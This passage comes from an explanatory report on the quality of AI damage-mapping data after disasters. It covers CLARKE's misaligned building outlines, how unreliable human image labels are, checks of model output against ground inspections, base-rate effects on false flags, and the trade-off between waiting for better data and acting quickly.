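The building outlines are off in different directions and by different distances, even within one map, so moving them all together doesn't fix the problem. At Dekle Beach, the researchers corrected the 46 outlines by hand, using 13 adjustments that they each applied to a group of nearby buildings. When they ran the model on the full-size image with the original outlines and again with the corrected ones, the label changed for 18 of the 46 buildings (39.1%). In an example from Tioga County, six of seven labels changed.

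Correcting outlines by hand delays the map. If the team skips the correction, emergency managers get the map sooner but probably won't know how to account for the misplaced outlines.

### Changed labels and wrong labels

The figures of 82.6% and 39.1% measure label disagreement, the share of buildings that got different labels in two runs. They are not error rates, and Manzini and colleagues say their account of the deployment is "not a study of the accuracy or correctness" of the system.

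Suppose a model labels 25 of 46 buildings correctly when the building outlines are misplaced. Correcting the outlines changes 18 labels: six from right to wrong, six from wrong to right, and six from one wrong label to another. The two sets of labels disagree on 39.1% of the buildings, but the model still gets 25 right. Better outlines probably do help, but the disagreement rate doesn't measure how much.

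In a later paper, published in November 2025, Manzini and colleagues wrote that misalignment "degraded model performance by at least 39.1%", but the figure came from the same comparison of labels, not from a measurement of model performance.

The team's own tests in that paper give a better idea of how much the faults matter. They scored the model with F1, which combines false positives and false negatives. For one category, such as "destroyed", the formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of buildings the model correctly puts in the category, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it misses. If ten houses are destroyed and the model finds six of them but also marks two others as destroyed, F1 is 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or 0.67. The team averaged the scores for all five categories, giving each equal weight.

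The model scored 0.554 with corrected outlines and 0.524 with uncorrected ones on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that it had not trained on. Random labelling scored 0.175. Misalignment reduced the model's score by about 5%, and none of the other seven models the team tried lost much more than 0.03. Misplaced outlines can harm some models far more. The 2024 alignment study by Manzini and colleagues cites earlier research in which position errors cut a model's F-score by 83%. Dekle Beach may have been worse than the test set, but the 39.1% figure is not enough to establish that.

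With an average F1 of 0.554, the model also makes many mistakes even when the outlines are right. Its labels could help a manager find the worst-hit streets, but a single label is a weak basis for deciding whether to send a crew to that house.

### Map files in a room without map software

The final problem in 2024 was using the model's output. The researchers had expected emergency managers to want map files (GeoJSON and KML) giving each building's location and damage label, but reading these files takes specialist software and someone who knows how to use it. During Debby, the team could turn to one mapping specialist at an emergency operations centre, who soon had too much other work.

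For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDF documents with street addresses, which staff could open on an ordinary computer. Agencies still wanted different formats. In *Inside the Drone-Powered 'Magic Box' for Emergency Management* (Magill, 2025), Robin Murphy, who leads the project, describes one agency as saying "Just give me the spreadsheet", while another wants only the image overlays. A duty officer who can't open the file can't use even an accurate label, so usability was as much a data quality problem here as resolution.

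### Disasters the model has never seen

Every disaster differs somewhat from those in a model's training data. CLARKE did poorly on the images from Pennsylvania, and its developers think this is likely because its training data contain no mountainous regions. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change between disasters. The damage may look different, as a burnt house does from a flooded one. The share of damaged buildings may also differ, so a model trained on disasters with widespread destruction may overstate the effects of a mild storm.

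This weakness doesn't show in many published test scores. Developers often cut satellite images into small tiles and split them at random between training and testing, so tiles from the same hurricane end up in both sets. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) compares this method with leaving a whole disaster out of training. The models classified tiles by whether they contained at least one damaged building. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on damaged and undamaged tiles, where guessing gives 0.5.

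| Information given to the classifier | xView2 dataset | BRIGHT dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images before and after, familiar disasters | 0.807 | 0.818 |
| Images before and after, new disaster | 0.638 | 0.568 |
| Only the image from before, new disaster | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Only the number of buildings in the tile, new disaster | 0.629 | 0.653 |

On BRIGHT, the models did as well with only the image from before the disaster, which cannot show any damage. Counting buildings worked better than either, because a tile with more buildings is more likely to contain a damaged one. Shibli and colleagues call such clues shortcuts. These patterns are real, but a rescue team can't use them to find out which building was hit. A purpose-built system should do better, because these were general-purpose image models with a simple classifier on top, and they were not set up to handle BRIGHT's post-disaster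 radar images well.

*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest on the BRIGHT data in which purpose-built systems also lost most of their performance on unfamiliar disasters. Teams had to find each building, trace it and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The contest combined all three tasks into one score from 0 to 1, which is much stricter than counting correct labels. The best score was 0.513 on familiar disasters and 0.182 on two disasters absent from the training data, a California wildfire and a hurricane in Jamaica. The team that had led on the familiar disasters fell to 0.069.

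In the images of the two new disasters, about 65% of the buildings in the wildfire were destroyed, while 55% of those in the hurricane were damaged but standing. The winning team adjusted its system to each type of scene and trained it further on its own most confident guesses about the new images. These changes, along with combining several models, raised its score from 0.11 to 0.18. Responders could do the same in a real disaster because the method needs no new human labels, but training on guesses can reinforce a model's mistakes. Two disasters are a small sample, and the organisers had already aligned the images, which responders would have to do themselves.

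Scores can be higher on simpler tasks. *Artificial Intelligence for Earthquake Response* (Ebel, El Baz et al., 2026) reports an F1 of 0.71 for the winner of a contest that imitated real requests for earthquake maps. The contest used ordinary satellite photographs and only two damage categories, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from BRIGHT.

The type of mistake matters to responders as well as the number. In *Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026), one model correctly labelled 84.5% of undamaged buildings in familiar disasters but only 56.7% in a new one, at Tuscaloosa. It labelled about a third of the undamaged buildings there "minor damage". At that rate, in a town where 50 buildings have minor damage and 950 have none, the model would wrongly mark more than 300 intact buildings. Even if it also found all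 50 damaged ones, a crew checking the marked buildings would find damage at only about one in seven.

### CLARKE since 2024

CLARKE's developers had trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies by the time of their second 2025 paper. Of the 21 who answered a survey after the training, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said "maybe" and one said no. In September 2025, Thomas Manzini, one of the developers, told Magill that CLARKE was still in "early beta" and that the team would want to be closely involved in any deployment.

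CLARKE had a larger trial in May 2026, at a disaster exercise that Florida State University ran with drone teams from Florida and Missouri. With a newer building model, it processed nine maps in an average of 3.5 minutes each. Uploading a map took about an hour even with the wireless network intact, though nobody recorded exact times.

The building labels scored 0.834, this time on a version of F1 that equals the share of correct labels. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that called every building undamaged could have scored up to about 0.90. The exercise is therefore too weak to support Manzini and colleagues' claims that the building component is mature and transferred well to Missouri. The result does suggest that CLARKE won't always produce many false positives on new terrain, but it doesn't show how well the system finds damage there. The researchers acknowledge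 that the exercise was a poor test of the model on typical disaster damage.

CLARKE marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%. On one map, it labelled nearly 80% of the roads as totally damaged. The main cause was again misalignment. The model is designed for mapped lines that run down the middle of the road, so when a line is off, it may assess the verge instead. It also misclassified shadows and dark tar surfaces as damage. The researchers concluded that the road component was not ready for use in real disasters.

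Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) reports that 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on CLARKE by 24 November 2026. The university's article also promotes CLARKE as a way to find routes around damaged roads, but doesn't mention the result from May. A planner who trusted those road labels might send an ambulance on a long detour around an open street.

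In the same article, Manzini says that CLARKE delivers assessments "in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours". The computing is that fast, but in 2024 the images took about a day to arrive. Running the model beside the drone crew would remove most of that wait, because the crew could send a small table of labels instead of gigabytes of images. It would also let the model work on the full-size images. In *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini and Gottron report that CLARKE can now run on an ordinary laptop without a connection. In the May exercise, though, teams still uploaded their maps to a data manager, and the researchers say that someone skilled in machine learning must check the results, which may be difficult for a crew in the field that has no such person.

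Manzini and Gottron also describe work on models that handle different resolutions and on software that aligns outlines automatically. The team is comparing drone data with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian to find out how reliable the labels are.

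## How reliable are the labels that damage models learn from?

CLARKE learned from labels that people assigned by looking at drone images, and its developers score it against the same kind of labels. Other developers work the same way. *Now you see it, Now you don't* lists 11 datasets for training damage models, released between 2017 and 2025, and people labelled all of them from overhead images. Inspectors visit buildings after a disaster, but privacy rules and restrictions on sharing between agencies often prevent developers from getting the inspection records.

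A test against these labels measures whether the model agrees with a person who looked at the same picture. Suppose a flood ruins the ground floor of a house and then drains away, leaving the roof intact and no visible mud. The labeller marks the house "no damage". A model trained on many such labels does the same, and the test counts its answer as correct, so the model could score 100% and still miss every house of this kind.

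Large sets of inspection records exist. *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026) uses records for 12,081 structures that CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, classified after the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. It examines how vegetation and the built environment related to losses, and does not train a model to read images. Checking image labels against these records would be a fairly easy test anyway, because the fire mostly either destroyed houses or spared them. Inspectors classed 56% of the homes as destroyed, and too few had intermediate damage for the study to model those categories reliably.

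### Two seconds per building

The team behind CLARKE has since published a study of how people label these images. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) analyses 74,128 building labels in images from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites. Of the 187 people who made the first labels, 172 were high-school students, seven were middle-school students and eight were university students on the research team. The school students had about seven minutes of instruction, then about 45 minutes of labelling while the organisers corrected their misunderstandings, then worked unsupervised. The median time per building outline was two seconds on drone images and slightly less on the others.

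Two seconds may be enough to label an intact house in a clear picture. Corrections from the two rounds of review, first by one person and then by a committee, are better evidence of label quality than labeling time.

| Source of the image | First labels that the committee changed | Labels that the committee changed after one reviewer had approved them |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Unknown, because the team did not keep the first labels | 6.85% |
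| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 36.95% | 20.86% |

Single reviewers changed too few labels by the committee's standard. The committee kept 77% of the changes that reviewers made to satellite labels, but it also changed about 20% of the satellite labels that reviewers had left alone. By the same standard, the students' first labels showed slightly too much damage in satellite images and too little in images from crewed aircraft, so no single correction would fix both.

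Many datasets get less checking than this. xBD, the satellite dataset used in the xView2 contest, has labels for more than 850,000 building outlines. Its makers checked all of them for obvious errors, but experts reviewed only a random 4%. Reviewing that sample can help estimate how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't correct the errors in the other 96%. The students' revision rates may not apply to xBD, because different people labelled it.

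Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the committee's labels are not ground truth either. The committee members could discuss roofs that were hard to judge, but they saw the same images as the students.

### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

If overhead images are enough to establish damage, two images of the same building should lead to the same label. *Now you see it, Now you don't* tests this on 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, with about 90% of the buildings coming from Ian.

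The drone labels came from CRASAR-U-DROIDs. For the satellite images, 83 volunteers labelled the same building outlines using the same Joint Damage Scale. One reviewer checked each section of the map, and then at least two of the researchers reviewed every building together and changed 23.9% of the labels. Nobody saw the drone images or labels during labelling or review.

Each building appeared in about two satellite images on average, so the amount of disagreement depends on which one the researchers compare with the drone image.

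| Satellite image used for each building | Buildings whose satellite and drone labels differ |
|---|---|
| One that matches the drone label, if there is one | 29% |
| The one closest in time to the drone flight | 32% |
| The one closest in time to the disaster | 33% |
| One that does not match the drone label, if there is one | 36% |

The study's headline figure, 29.02%, is therefore a minimum. An agency could not choose its satellite images that way without already knowing the drone labels, so in practice it could expect about a third of the labels to differ.

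The satellite labels generally showed less damage than the drone labels. About 21% more buildings had the label "no damage" in the satellite set, and roughly 40% fewer had "minor damage". Among the buildings with "major damage" in the drone labels, about 2.4 times as many had a milder satellite label as had the same one. Only the counts for "destroyed" were close, differing by less than 5%. This makes sense, since a collapsed house is visible when each pixel covers 30 cm, but a few missing shingles may not be. However, similar counts don't prove that the same houses were labeled "destroyed" in both sets.

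People might also label inconsistently regardless of the type of image. To test this, the researchers compared 16,261 pairs of satellite views, each pair showing the same building, and the labels differed in only 7.4% of pairs. They conclude that inconsistent satellite labelling can't explain the gap between satellite and drone labels. That is probably right, because random inconsistency would be unlikely to push the satellite labels so steadily towards less damage. But the 7.4% is likely to be too low, because the reviewers looked at all the satellite views of a building at once, which makes it easy to give them matching labels. The drone labels had gone through a separate review, so some of the 29% may come from differences between reviewers.

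The audit can't establish which source is right, because it has no inspections to compare them with. Drone images are roughly ten times finer than satellite images, which is a good reason to trust them more on roofs. But both are taken from above and can miss water damage inside a house. The audit shows only that the satellite labels report less damage than the drone labels, and both may under-report the actual damage. It also covers only hurricanes, so the gap could be larger or smaller after an earthquake.

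Developers can't solve the problem by attaching labels from drone images to satellite images, because the model would learn to predict damage that isn't visible in the satellite images.

*Now you see it, Now you don't* also argues that a 10% gain in agreement with image labels has questionable value when two sets of image labels differ by 29%. This seems too sweeping. A model would probably be more useful if it got better at finding collapsed buildings, since the two sources count about the same number of them. But improvement in separating "no damage" from "minor damage" in satellite images might only mean that the model's output matches its labellers' judgments more closely.

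### Checks against inspections on the ground

In 2025, Manzini and colleagues knew of two formally documented deployments of satellite damage models in real disasters. Both were in 2023, one after a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, and the other after the earthquakes in Turkey. Researchers have since at least partly compared both sets of results with reports from the ground.

A tornado struck Rolling Fork on 24 March 2023. A satellite photographed the town the next day, and a day later Microsoft researchers gave the American Red Cross damage estimates for 1,347 buildings. The estimates came from a model trained on 153 examples that the researchers had labelled in that one image. Red Cross workers later assessed 909 addresses on site, and the researchers matched 830 of these to a building.

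*Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) reports the model's results against both kinds of label. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, and recall is the share of damaged buildings that the model flags. Average precision combines the two over different cut-offs for how much of a building must look damaged before the model flags it.

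| Measure | 250 labels from the satellite image | 830 inspections, counting "major damage" and "destroyed" | 830 inspections, counting only "destroyed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

About four in every 100 flags were false when checked against the image labels, but about 14 were false when checked against the inspections for major damage or destruction. A team that had seen only the comparison with the image labels would have expected far fewer wasted visits than it got.

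Labellers misreading the image explains only part of the fall in precision. The comparison counted buildings that inspectors rated "affected" or "minor damage" as undamaged, so some of the false flags were probably on buildings with slight damage. This narrower definition of damage may also explain why recall went up. The researchers also converted street addresses into map points and matched each point to the nearest building within 20 metres, which must have paired some inspections with the wrong house. The model did well overall, but a tornado that tears off roofs is close to the best case for overhead imagery.

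A newer and less reassuring check, *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025), compared two models' maps of three Turkish cities with the condition of 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. One model came from Microsoft and its partners, and the other from Google and the UN World Food Programme. Each found 43% of the damaged facilities, or three out of seven.

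The researchers had ground reports for the dialysis centres but not for the hospitals, so two of them judged the hospitals from satellite images. The Microsoft model found all three damaged hospitals and none of the four damaged dialysis centres. If a model and a human labeller miss the same damage in an image, the model will score better against the labeller's judgments than against ground reports. These results fit that explanation, but seven buildings are far too few to establish it. Hospitals also tend to be larger, which may make damage to them easier to see.

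Models misjudged visible damage as well as hidden damage. In a review of images of 50 facilities, at least one model had misjudged the damage at 11 of them. Six of the 11 appeared completely destroyed, with rubble that a person could see.

Both models found more of the damaged facilities when the researchers used them to rate areas of about an eighth of a square kilometre instead of single buildings. Counting every facility in a badly hit area as probably damaged identified five of the seven damaged facilities with the Microsoft model and four with the Google model, but it also produced more false positives. A planner deciding which neighbourhood needs a field hospital might accept those errors, but one deciding where to send dialysis patients tonight needs to know whether a particular building is damaged.

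Most deployments do not check their labels against field inspections. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform on which analysts without machine learning skills can train a new model for each disaster. The platform and its predecessors have supported responses to 31 events since 2023. The platform's reports include precision and recall, but analysts normally produce the labels used to calculate them by looking at the image again. Robinson and colleagues write that, without field inspections, the scores measure "agreement with an expert reading of the scene", and that damage under an intact roof is not counted.

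### Lake Charles after Hurricane Laura

People can misjudge damage from a distance even when no AI is involved. Hurricane Laura hit south-western Louisiana on 27 August 2020, when pandemic restrictions prevented FEMA staff from inspecting homes in person. FEMA relied partly on drone images and on "windshield assessments", in which an inspector looks at a house from a vehicle.

According to the US National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), these methods classified too many houses in Lake Charles as "substantially damaged". As a result, repairable houses were "slated for demolition". An owner who had to rebuild would also lose an exemption for older houses and need a foundation more than 50% higher. The city eventually had local engineers reassess the properties to reverse the results. The reassessment left damaged homes exposed to the weather for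 longer, in a place that Hurricane Delta struck six weeks after Hurricane Laura.

*Now you see it, Now you don't* cites this case as a warning to developers and reports that the mislabelling caused repairable houses to be demolished. The original account makes a weaker claim and doesn't report how many of the houses were demolished. That account's evidence from Louisiana comes from panels that the National Academies held with 30 officials and community workers in late 2022, more than two years after the storm. It doesn't report how many houses were misjudged or distinguish errors made from drone images from those made by looking through a car window.

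The case shows what effect a wrong damage category can have once an agency attaches consequences to it. Local officials told the National Academies that they intended to eliminate virtual inspections. Remote assessment in Lake Charles exaggerated the damage, which is the opposite of the error in the satellite audit, so an agency can't correct its maps by assuming that images always show too little damage.

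Lake Charles had time to send engineers because the decision was about repairs. A search team given a wrong address in the first few hours has usually lost time on it before anyone can correct the map.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a model trained on accurate labels can produce a poor list of addresses if damage is rare. Suppose 500 of an area's 10,000 buildings (5%) are badly damaged, and a model flags 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its list would contain 400 badly damaged buildings and 475 others, so more than half of the entries would be wrong.

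| | Model flags the building | Model doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly damaged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not badly damaged | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 875 flags (46%) are correct. False flags outnumber correct ones because the model checks 19 other buildings for every badly damaged one. It labels 94% of all buildings correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 95% correctly.

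The list is still useful, because a crew working through the flagged buildings would find bad damage at nearly one in two, compared with one in 20 if it visited buildings at random. Treating the list as a count of damaged buildings would be dangerous, and so would ruling out the unflagged buildings, because they include 100 badly damaged ones that the model missed.

With the same error rates, the model's flags are much more reliable when damage is more common. In the May 2026 drone exercise that Manzini and colleagues describe, 9.7% of the buildings were damaged, and at that rate 63% of the model's flags would be correct. At 56%, the share of homes that the Palisades inspections recorded as destroyed, 95% would be correct. A developer who tests a model on a devastated neighbourhood can therefore truthfully report that its flags are nearly always right, even though most of them may be wrong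 when a county uses it after a moderate storm.

Bad labels make this worse, and the test can't detect it. Suppose only 400 of the 500 badly damaged buildings look damaged from above, and the labellers mark the other 100 as intact. A model that catches 80% of the visible cases finds 320. If it treats the hidden cases like any other intact building, it flags about five of them by accident. It misses about 175 badly damaged buildings instead of 100, but its recall measured against these labels is still 80%.

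### Two towns with equal damage

Label errors can also send aid to the wrong place, even when every label is a fair reading of its image. Suppose two towns each have 500 badly damaged buildings. Drone images of the first reveal 80% of the damage. The second has only satellite images, which reveal 40%. For simplicity, assume there are no false positives.

The map shows 400 badly damaged buildings in the first town and 200 in the second, but each town actually has 500. If an agency divides 900 emergency shelter kits in proportion to the mapped counts, the first town gets 600 and the second gets 300. The first town then has 1.2 kits per badly damaged building and the second has 0.6, even though they need the same amount. If the agency sent more kits using the same counts, the first town would still get twice as many as the second.

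If the images revealed 40% of the damage in both towns, the split would be fair, though the agency would probably order too few kits overall. An error that differs between places affects both the size of the order and who gets the supplies. Mixing image sources can therefore be less fair than using the coarser source everywhere, even though the mixture contains more information.

Detection rates also vary in real responses, though less dramatically. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, Robinson and colleagues mapped several areas with HASTE and checked a sample of buildings in each. The last column applies their results to an invented case in which every area has 10,000 damaged buildings.

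| Area | Images | Recall | Precision | Buildings flagged if 10,000 had damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | Satellite | 96% | 82% | About 11,700 |
| Montego Bay | Satellite | 86% | 71% | About 12,100 |
| St Elizabeth | Aircraft | 76% | 91% | About 8,400 |

The number of buildings a model flags equals the number of damaged buildings multiplied by recall and divided by precision, because false positives add to the count and misses reduce it. An agency dividing aid in proportion to the raw counts would give Montego Bay about 45% more than St Elizabeth for the same number of damaged buildings. St Elizabeth had the lowest recall despite its sharper aerial images. One possible reason is that people checking sharper images can see more of the damage that the model missed.

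HASTE's reports use the checked samples to correct the totals and attach a margin of error. For Black River, the corrected estimate was 31,000 damaged buildings, with a 95% confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000. Cloud had hidden 65,000 of the area's 110,000 building outlines, and the estimate left out buildings smaller than 50 square metres. The people who checked the samples also worked from images, so their corrections could account for damage the model missed but not for damage that wasn't visible in any image.

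## When is it worth waiting for better data?

Drone flights, hand-corrected outlines and visits by inspectors all improve a damage map, but they take time. Delay is also a quality problem, because even a perfect map can't help the rescue coordinator decide where to send the last team if it arrives after that team has left.

### Late data and outdated data

Late data can still be accurate, but they arrive after the decision has been made. For example, if a list of collapsed buildings arrives three days after an earthquake, search teams have already chosen their sites. Outdated data were accurate when collected but no longer are. Flood edges, open roads and free shelter beds can change within hours, so a bed count made at breakfast may reach the emergency operations centre in seconds but be wrong by noon.

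*Increasing Timeliness of Satellite-Based Flood Mapping Using Early Warning Systems* (2021) describes how Copernicus, the EU's satellite mapping service, mapped the flooding of the river Ebro in Spain in April 2018. The service released its first map shortly after midnight on 14 April, using a satellite image taken at 17:54 the evening before. Radar images showed 34.4 square kilometres under water on 13 April and 72.2 in the same area on 15 April. A planner still using the first map on 15 April would have missed more than half of the flood, even though the map came only about 15 hours after the request. Even with faster delivery, the planner would have needed a second image and a clear date on the first.

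### The value of information

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with a report than without it. A report that could not change the decision has no value, however accurate it is. If it could change the decision, it is worth waiting for only when the expected gain is larger than the expected harm from the delay.

Suppose 100 people are trapped at one of two sites, and the only rescue team can go to just one site. The evidence so far gives a probability of 0.6 that the people are at site A and 0.4 that they are at site B. If the team leaves now for the right site, it saves 80 people, and every hour of delay reduces that by five. If it goes to the wrong site, it saves nobody. Going to A now therefore saves 0.6 × 80 = 48 people on average, and going to B saves 32.

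A drone crew offers to find out which site it is, and its report has a 90% chance of being right in either case. If the team waits *t* hours and follows the report, it saves 0.9 × (80 − 5*t*) people on average. With no wait, the average is 72 people, 24 more than if the team goes to A at once. Each hour of waiting lowers that average by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 people, so the advantage disappears after 24 ÷ 4.5, or about 5.3 hours.

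| How often the report is right | People saved on average if it arrives at once | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 6.4 hours |
| 90% | 72 | 5.3 hours |
| 70% | 56 | 2.3 hours |
| 55% | 48, because the team ignores it | None |

A report that is right less than 60% of the time never changes the choice. In 100 such disasters, the people would be at A in 60 and at B in 40. A report that is right 55% of the time would wrongly name B in 27 of the 60 and correctly name B in 22 of the 40, so A is still the better choice even when the report names B.

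A rough report can be worth as much as a careful one if it comes sooner. For example, a report that is right 70% of the time and available immediately can save as many people as one that is right 90% of the time but takes about three and a half hours. A report's value also depends on what the team already knows. If the team were already 90% sure of the answer, the 90% report would add nothing.

To do this calculation, the team has to know how long the wait will be. *Resource Redistribution under Lack of Information* (2013), which simulates cities sharing supplies after a disaster, similarly concludes that waiting for complete information makes sense if the delays are known to be short and speed is not crucial. But people who request satellite maps often can't tell when the finished maps will be available, according to Friedemann, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025) in *Supporting Situational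 Awareness for an Improved Triggering of Satellite-Based Emergency Mapping*.

### How long maps and assessments take

The Copernicus Emergency Management Service (2025) says that it delivers rapid maps in 24 to 48 hours on average and five days at most. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, users activated the service within four hours, and the first map grading building damage took 40 hours (Copernicus Emergency Management Service, 2023). The rescue team in the example would have had nobody left to save after 16 hours. Consorseguros reports that during the wildfires in western Spain in August 2025, the first maps came nine hours after the request.

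These figures can make the service look faster than it is when they count time from a request. In June 2020, Ukraine received its first flood map within about six hours, one of the fastest deliveries the service had made. But the EU's flood forecasters had asked for satellite images two days before the map was requested, and the satellites had already taken them by the time the request came.

The timeline is more detailed for the magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 earthquakes that struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. *The Power of Data* (2026) is the UN Development Programme's account of its own work, so it is a better source for dates than for benefits. *2026 Venezuela earthquake* is a public collection of damage labels from AI models, and the World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026) is an official damage estimate.

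| Date | Days after the earthquakes | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 25 June | 0 to 1 | UNDP had a first analysis ready for the government within hours |
| 26 June | 2 | UNDP published a national estimate of $6.7 billion in damage, and satellites photographed Caracas and La Guaira |
| 28 June | 4 | AI damage labels came out for five areas |
| 29 June | 5 | UNDP estimated 1.2 million tonnes of debris |
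| 2 July | 8 | The AI labels covered six areas, and volunteers had finished checking one |
| Mid-July | About 21 | UNDP raised its debris estimate to 2.1 million tonnes |
| 23 July | 29 | The embargo on the World Bank's report, dated 13 July, ended |
| 3 August | 40 | The government had activated a formal assessment of recovery needs |

The embargo restricted publication, so officials may have seen the World Bank's damage estimate before its release on 23 July. By mid-July, the response was moving from rescuing survivors to recovering bodies, according to the IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. The published estimate came too late to help rescue people trapped under rubble, but probably early enough for anyone arranging money to rebuild.

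### The Eaton fire

Late information has affected warnings as well as maps. When the Eaton fire burned through Altadena, near Los Angeles, on the night of 7 January 2025, wind grounded the aircraft that would normally have tracked it, so commanders had no live picture of where it was going. *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) summarises a review the fire chief commissioned from the consultancy Citygate. It says evacuation orders stayed ahead of the fire until 2:18 a.m., when commanders began to extend them. The order for areas west of Lake Avenue came at 3:25 a.m. Of the 19 people who died, 18 lived west of that road, according to Pasadena Now.

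Official reviews differ on whether that order was late. LAist reported that an earlier review for the county, by McChrystal Group, found that hours passed between commanders suggesting evacuations west of Lake Avenue and the alerts going out. Citygate could not verify earlier reports that messages at 11:24 p.m. concerned a wider evacuation of Altadena, and says a newly found text shows they were about Sierra Madre, a different town. It concludes that commanders did not delay the orders, because the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until 5:13 a.m.

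The California State Auditor compared the alerts on people's phones with the fire's distance from each evacuation zone. According to *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026), nine groups of zones received alerts only once the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, and all 19 deaths occurred in those zones. This is compatible with Citygate's timeline, because an order can come before the main front crosses a road and still reach a household when flames are half a mile away.

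The auditor names the lack of aerial information, along with the wind and the fire's speed, as a reason officials struggled to tell which areas were at risk. That makes it a documented contributor to late warnings. The auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts caused or contributed to any deaths. A separate state review found no single failure that explains the losses (Becker, 2026, *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*).

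Extending an evacuation one area at a time, as the fire's spread becomes clear, has much the same effect as waiting for an aerial picture, though nobody in Altadena chose to wait. The alternative there was to clear a wider area because of the wind alone, at the risk of moving thousands of people unnecessarily. The fire department is now testing a satellite service that could track fires when aircraft can't fly.

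### Rough data now or better data later

*Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* (2025) argues that delaying a decision to get better data can cost lives, and that experience of similar crices can fill some of the gaps. Its most persuasive evidence concerns famine. On the five-phase scale that aid agencies use, a famine requires more than two deaths per 10,000 people a day, acute malnutrition above 30%, and extreme food shortages in more than 20% of households. In South Sudan, most of the excess deaths between 2014 and 2018 occurred in phases three and four, before an area met all three conditions. An agency that waited for proof of famine before sending aid would have been too late for most of those who died.

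Waiting can be worthwhile because early data can direct responders to the wrong place. Cloud hampered ordinary satellite photography in Venezuela, so radar, which works through cloud, was especially valuable. Researchers used radar data from the day after the earthquakes to estimate that 58,870 buildings were probably damaged or destroyed, according to Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage*. But their radar product detected no damage in Caracas, where a model using an ordinary image taken on 26 June labelled 246 buildings as destroyed and another 1,507 as having major damage.

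The Caracas labels may also be wrong, because volunteers had not finished checking them. UN-SPIDER's *Supporting the International Response* describes a similar doubt about Valencia, where areas that appear as "low damage" on radar may be severely damaged. A coordinator could reasonably have sent crews to places where the first radar data showed damage, but waited for a second source before ruling anywhere out.

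How long to wait also depends on what a change of mind would cost.

| Decision | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|
| Scheduling satellite images before a flood | The operator cancels the images or stores them |
| Sending a survey team to a district | Some hours of the team's time |
| Sending lorries of tents towards a region | A detour, if the tents are still on board |
| Ordering an evacuation | People can go home, after a disruptive and sometimes risky journey |
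| Sending the only heavy rescue team to one site | Hours in which trapped people may die |
| Demolishing a house | The owner cannot get it back |

In the rescue example, waiting is worth less if the team can correct a mistake. Suppose it can see within an hour that site A is empty and reach B in another hour, in time to save 70 people. Going to A now then saves 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76 people on average. Waiting for even a perfect report is then worthwhile only if it arrives within 48 minutes.

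Copernicus takes this kind of early action for floods. Between June 2016 and December 2020, 32 flood forecasts prompted requests for satellite images before anyone had asked for a map. In 18 cases, nobody later asked for one. In the other 14, the first map came an average of 16 hours after the user's request, compared with 29 hours for floods without such preparation. Users who asked within hours of the forecast still waited almost 25 hours, while those who asked about two days later waited six because the satellites had already been collecting images.

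UNDP's debris figures show how one estimate can suit some decisions and not others. The first estimate, 1.2 million tonnes, was 43% below the later one. It was good enough to show that La Guaira needed engineers and drone surveys, which the government could redirect. A contract for dump sites and lorries based on it would have covered little more than half of the rubble. UNDP warned that inspectors still had to validate the estimates, and the later figure became the basis for the national debris plan.

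Inaction can also be irreversible. Officials can cancel an evacuation order that proves unnecessary, but if they issue one an hour late, residents have an hour less to leave.

### When faster software helps

In the Copernicus flood records, scheduling a satellite and getting the image take up to 76% of the whole process. Producing and releasing the map after the image arrives takes four to five hours, so instant analysis would cut the average wait from 29 hours to about 24, which is still too long for many rescue decisions. The choice of sensor makes a bigger difference. After a request, radar images took an average of 13 hours to acquire, compared with 44 hours for ordinary optical images.

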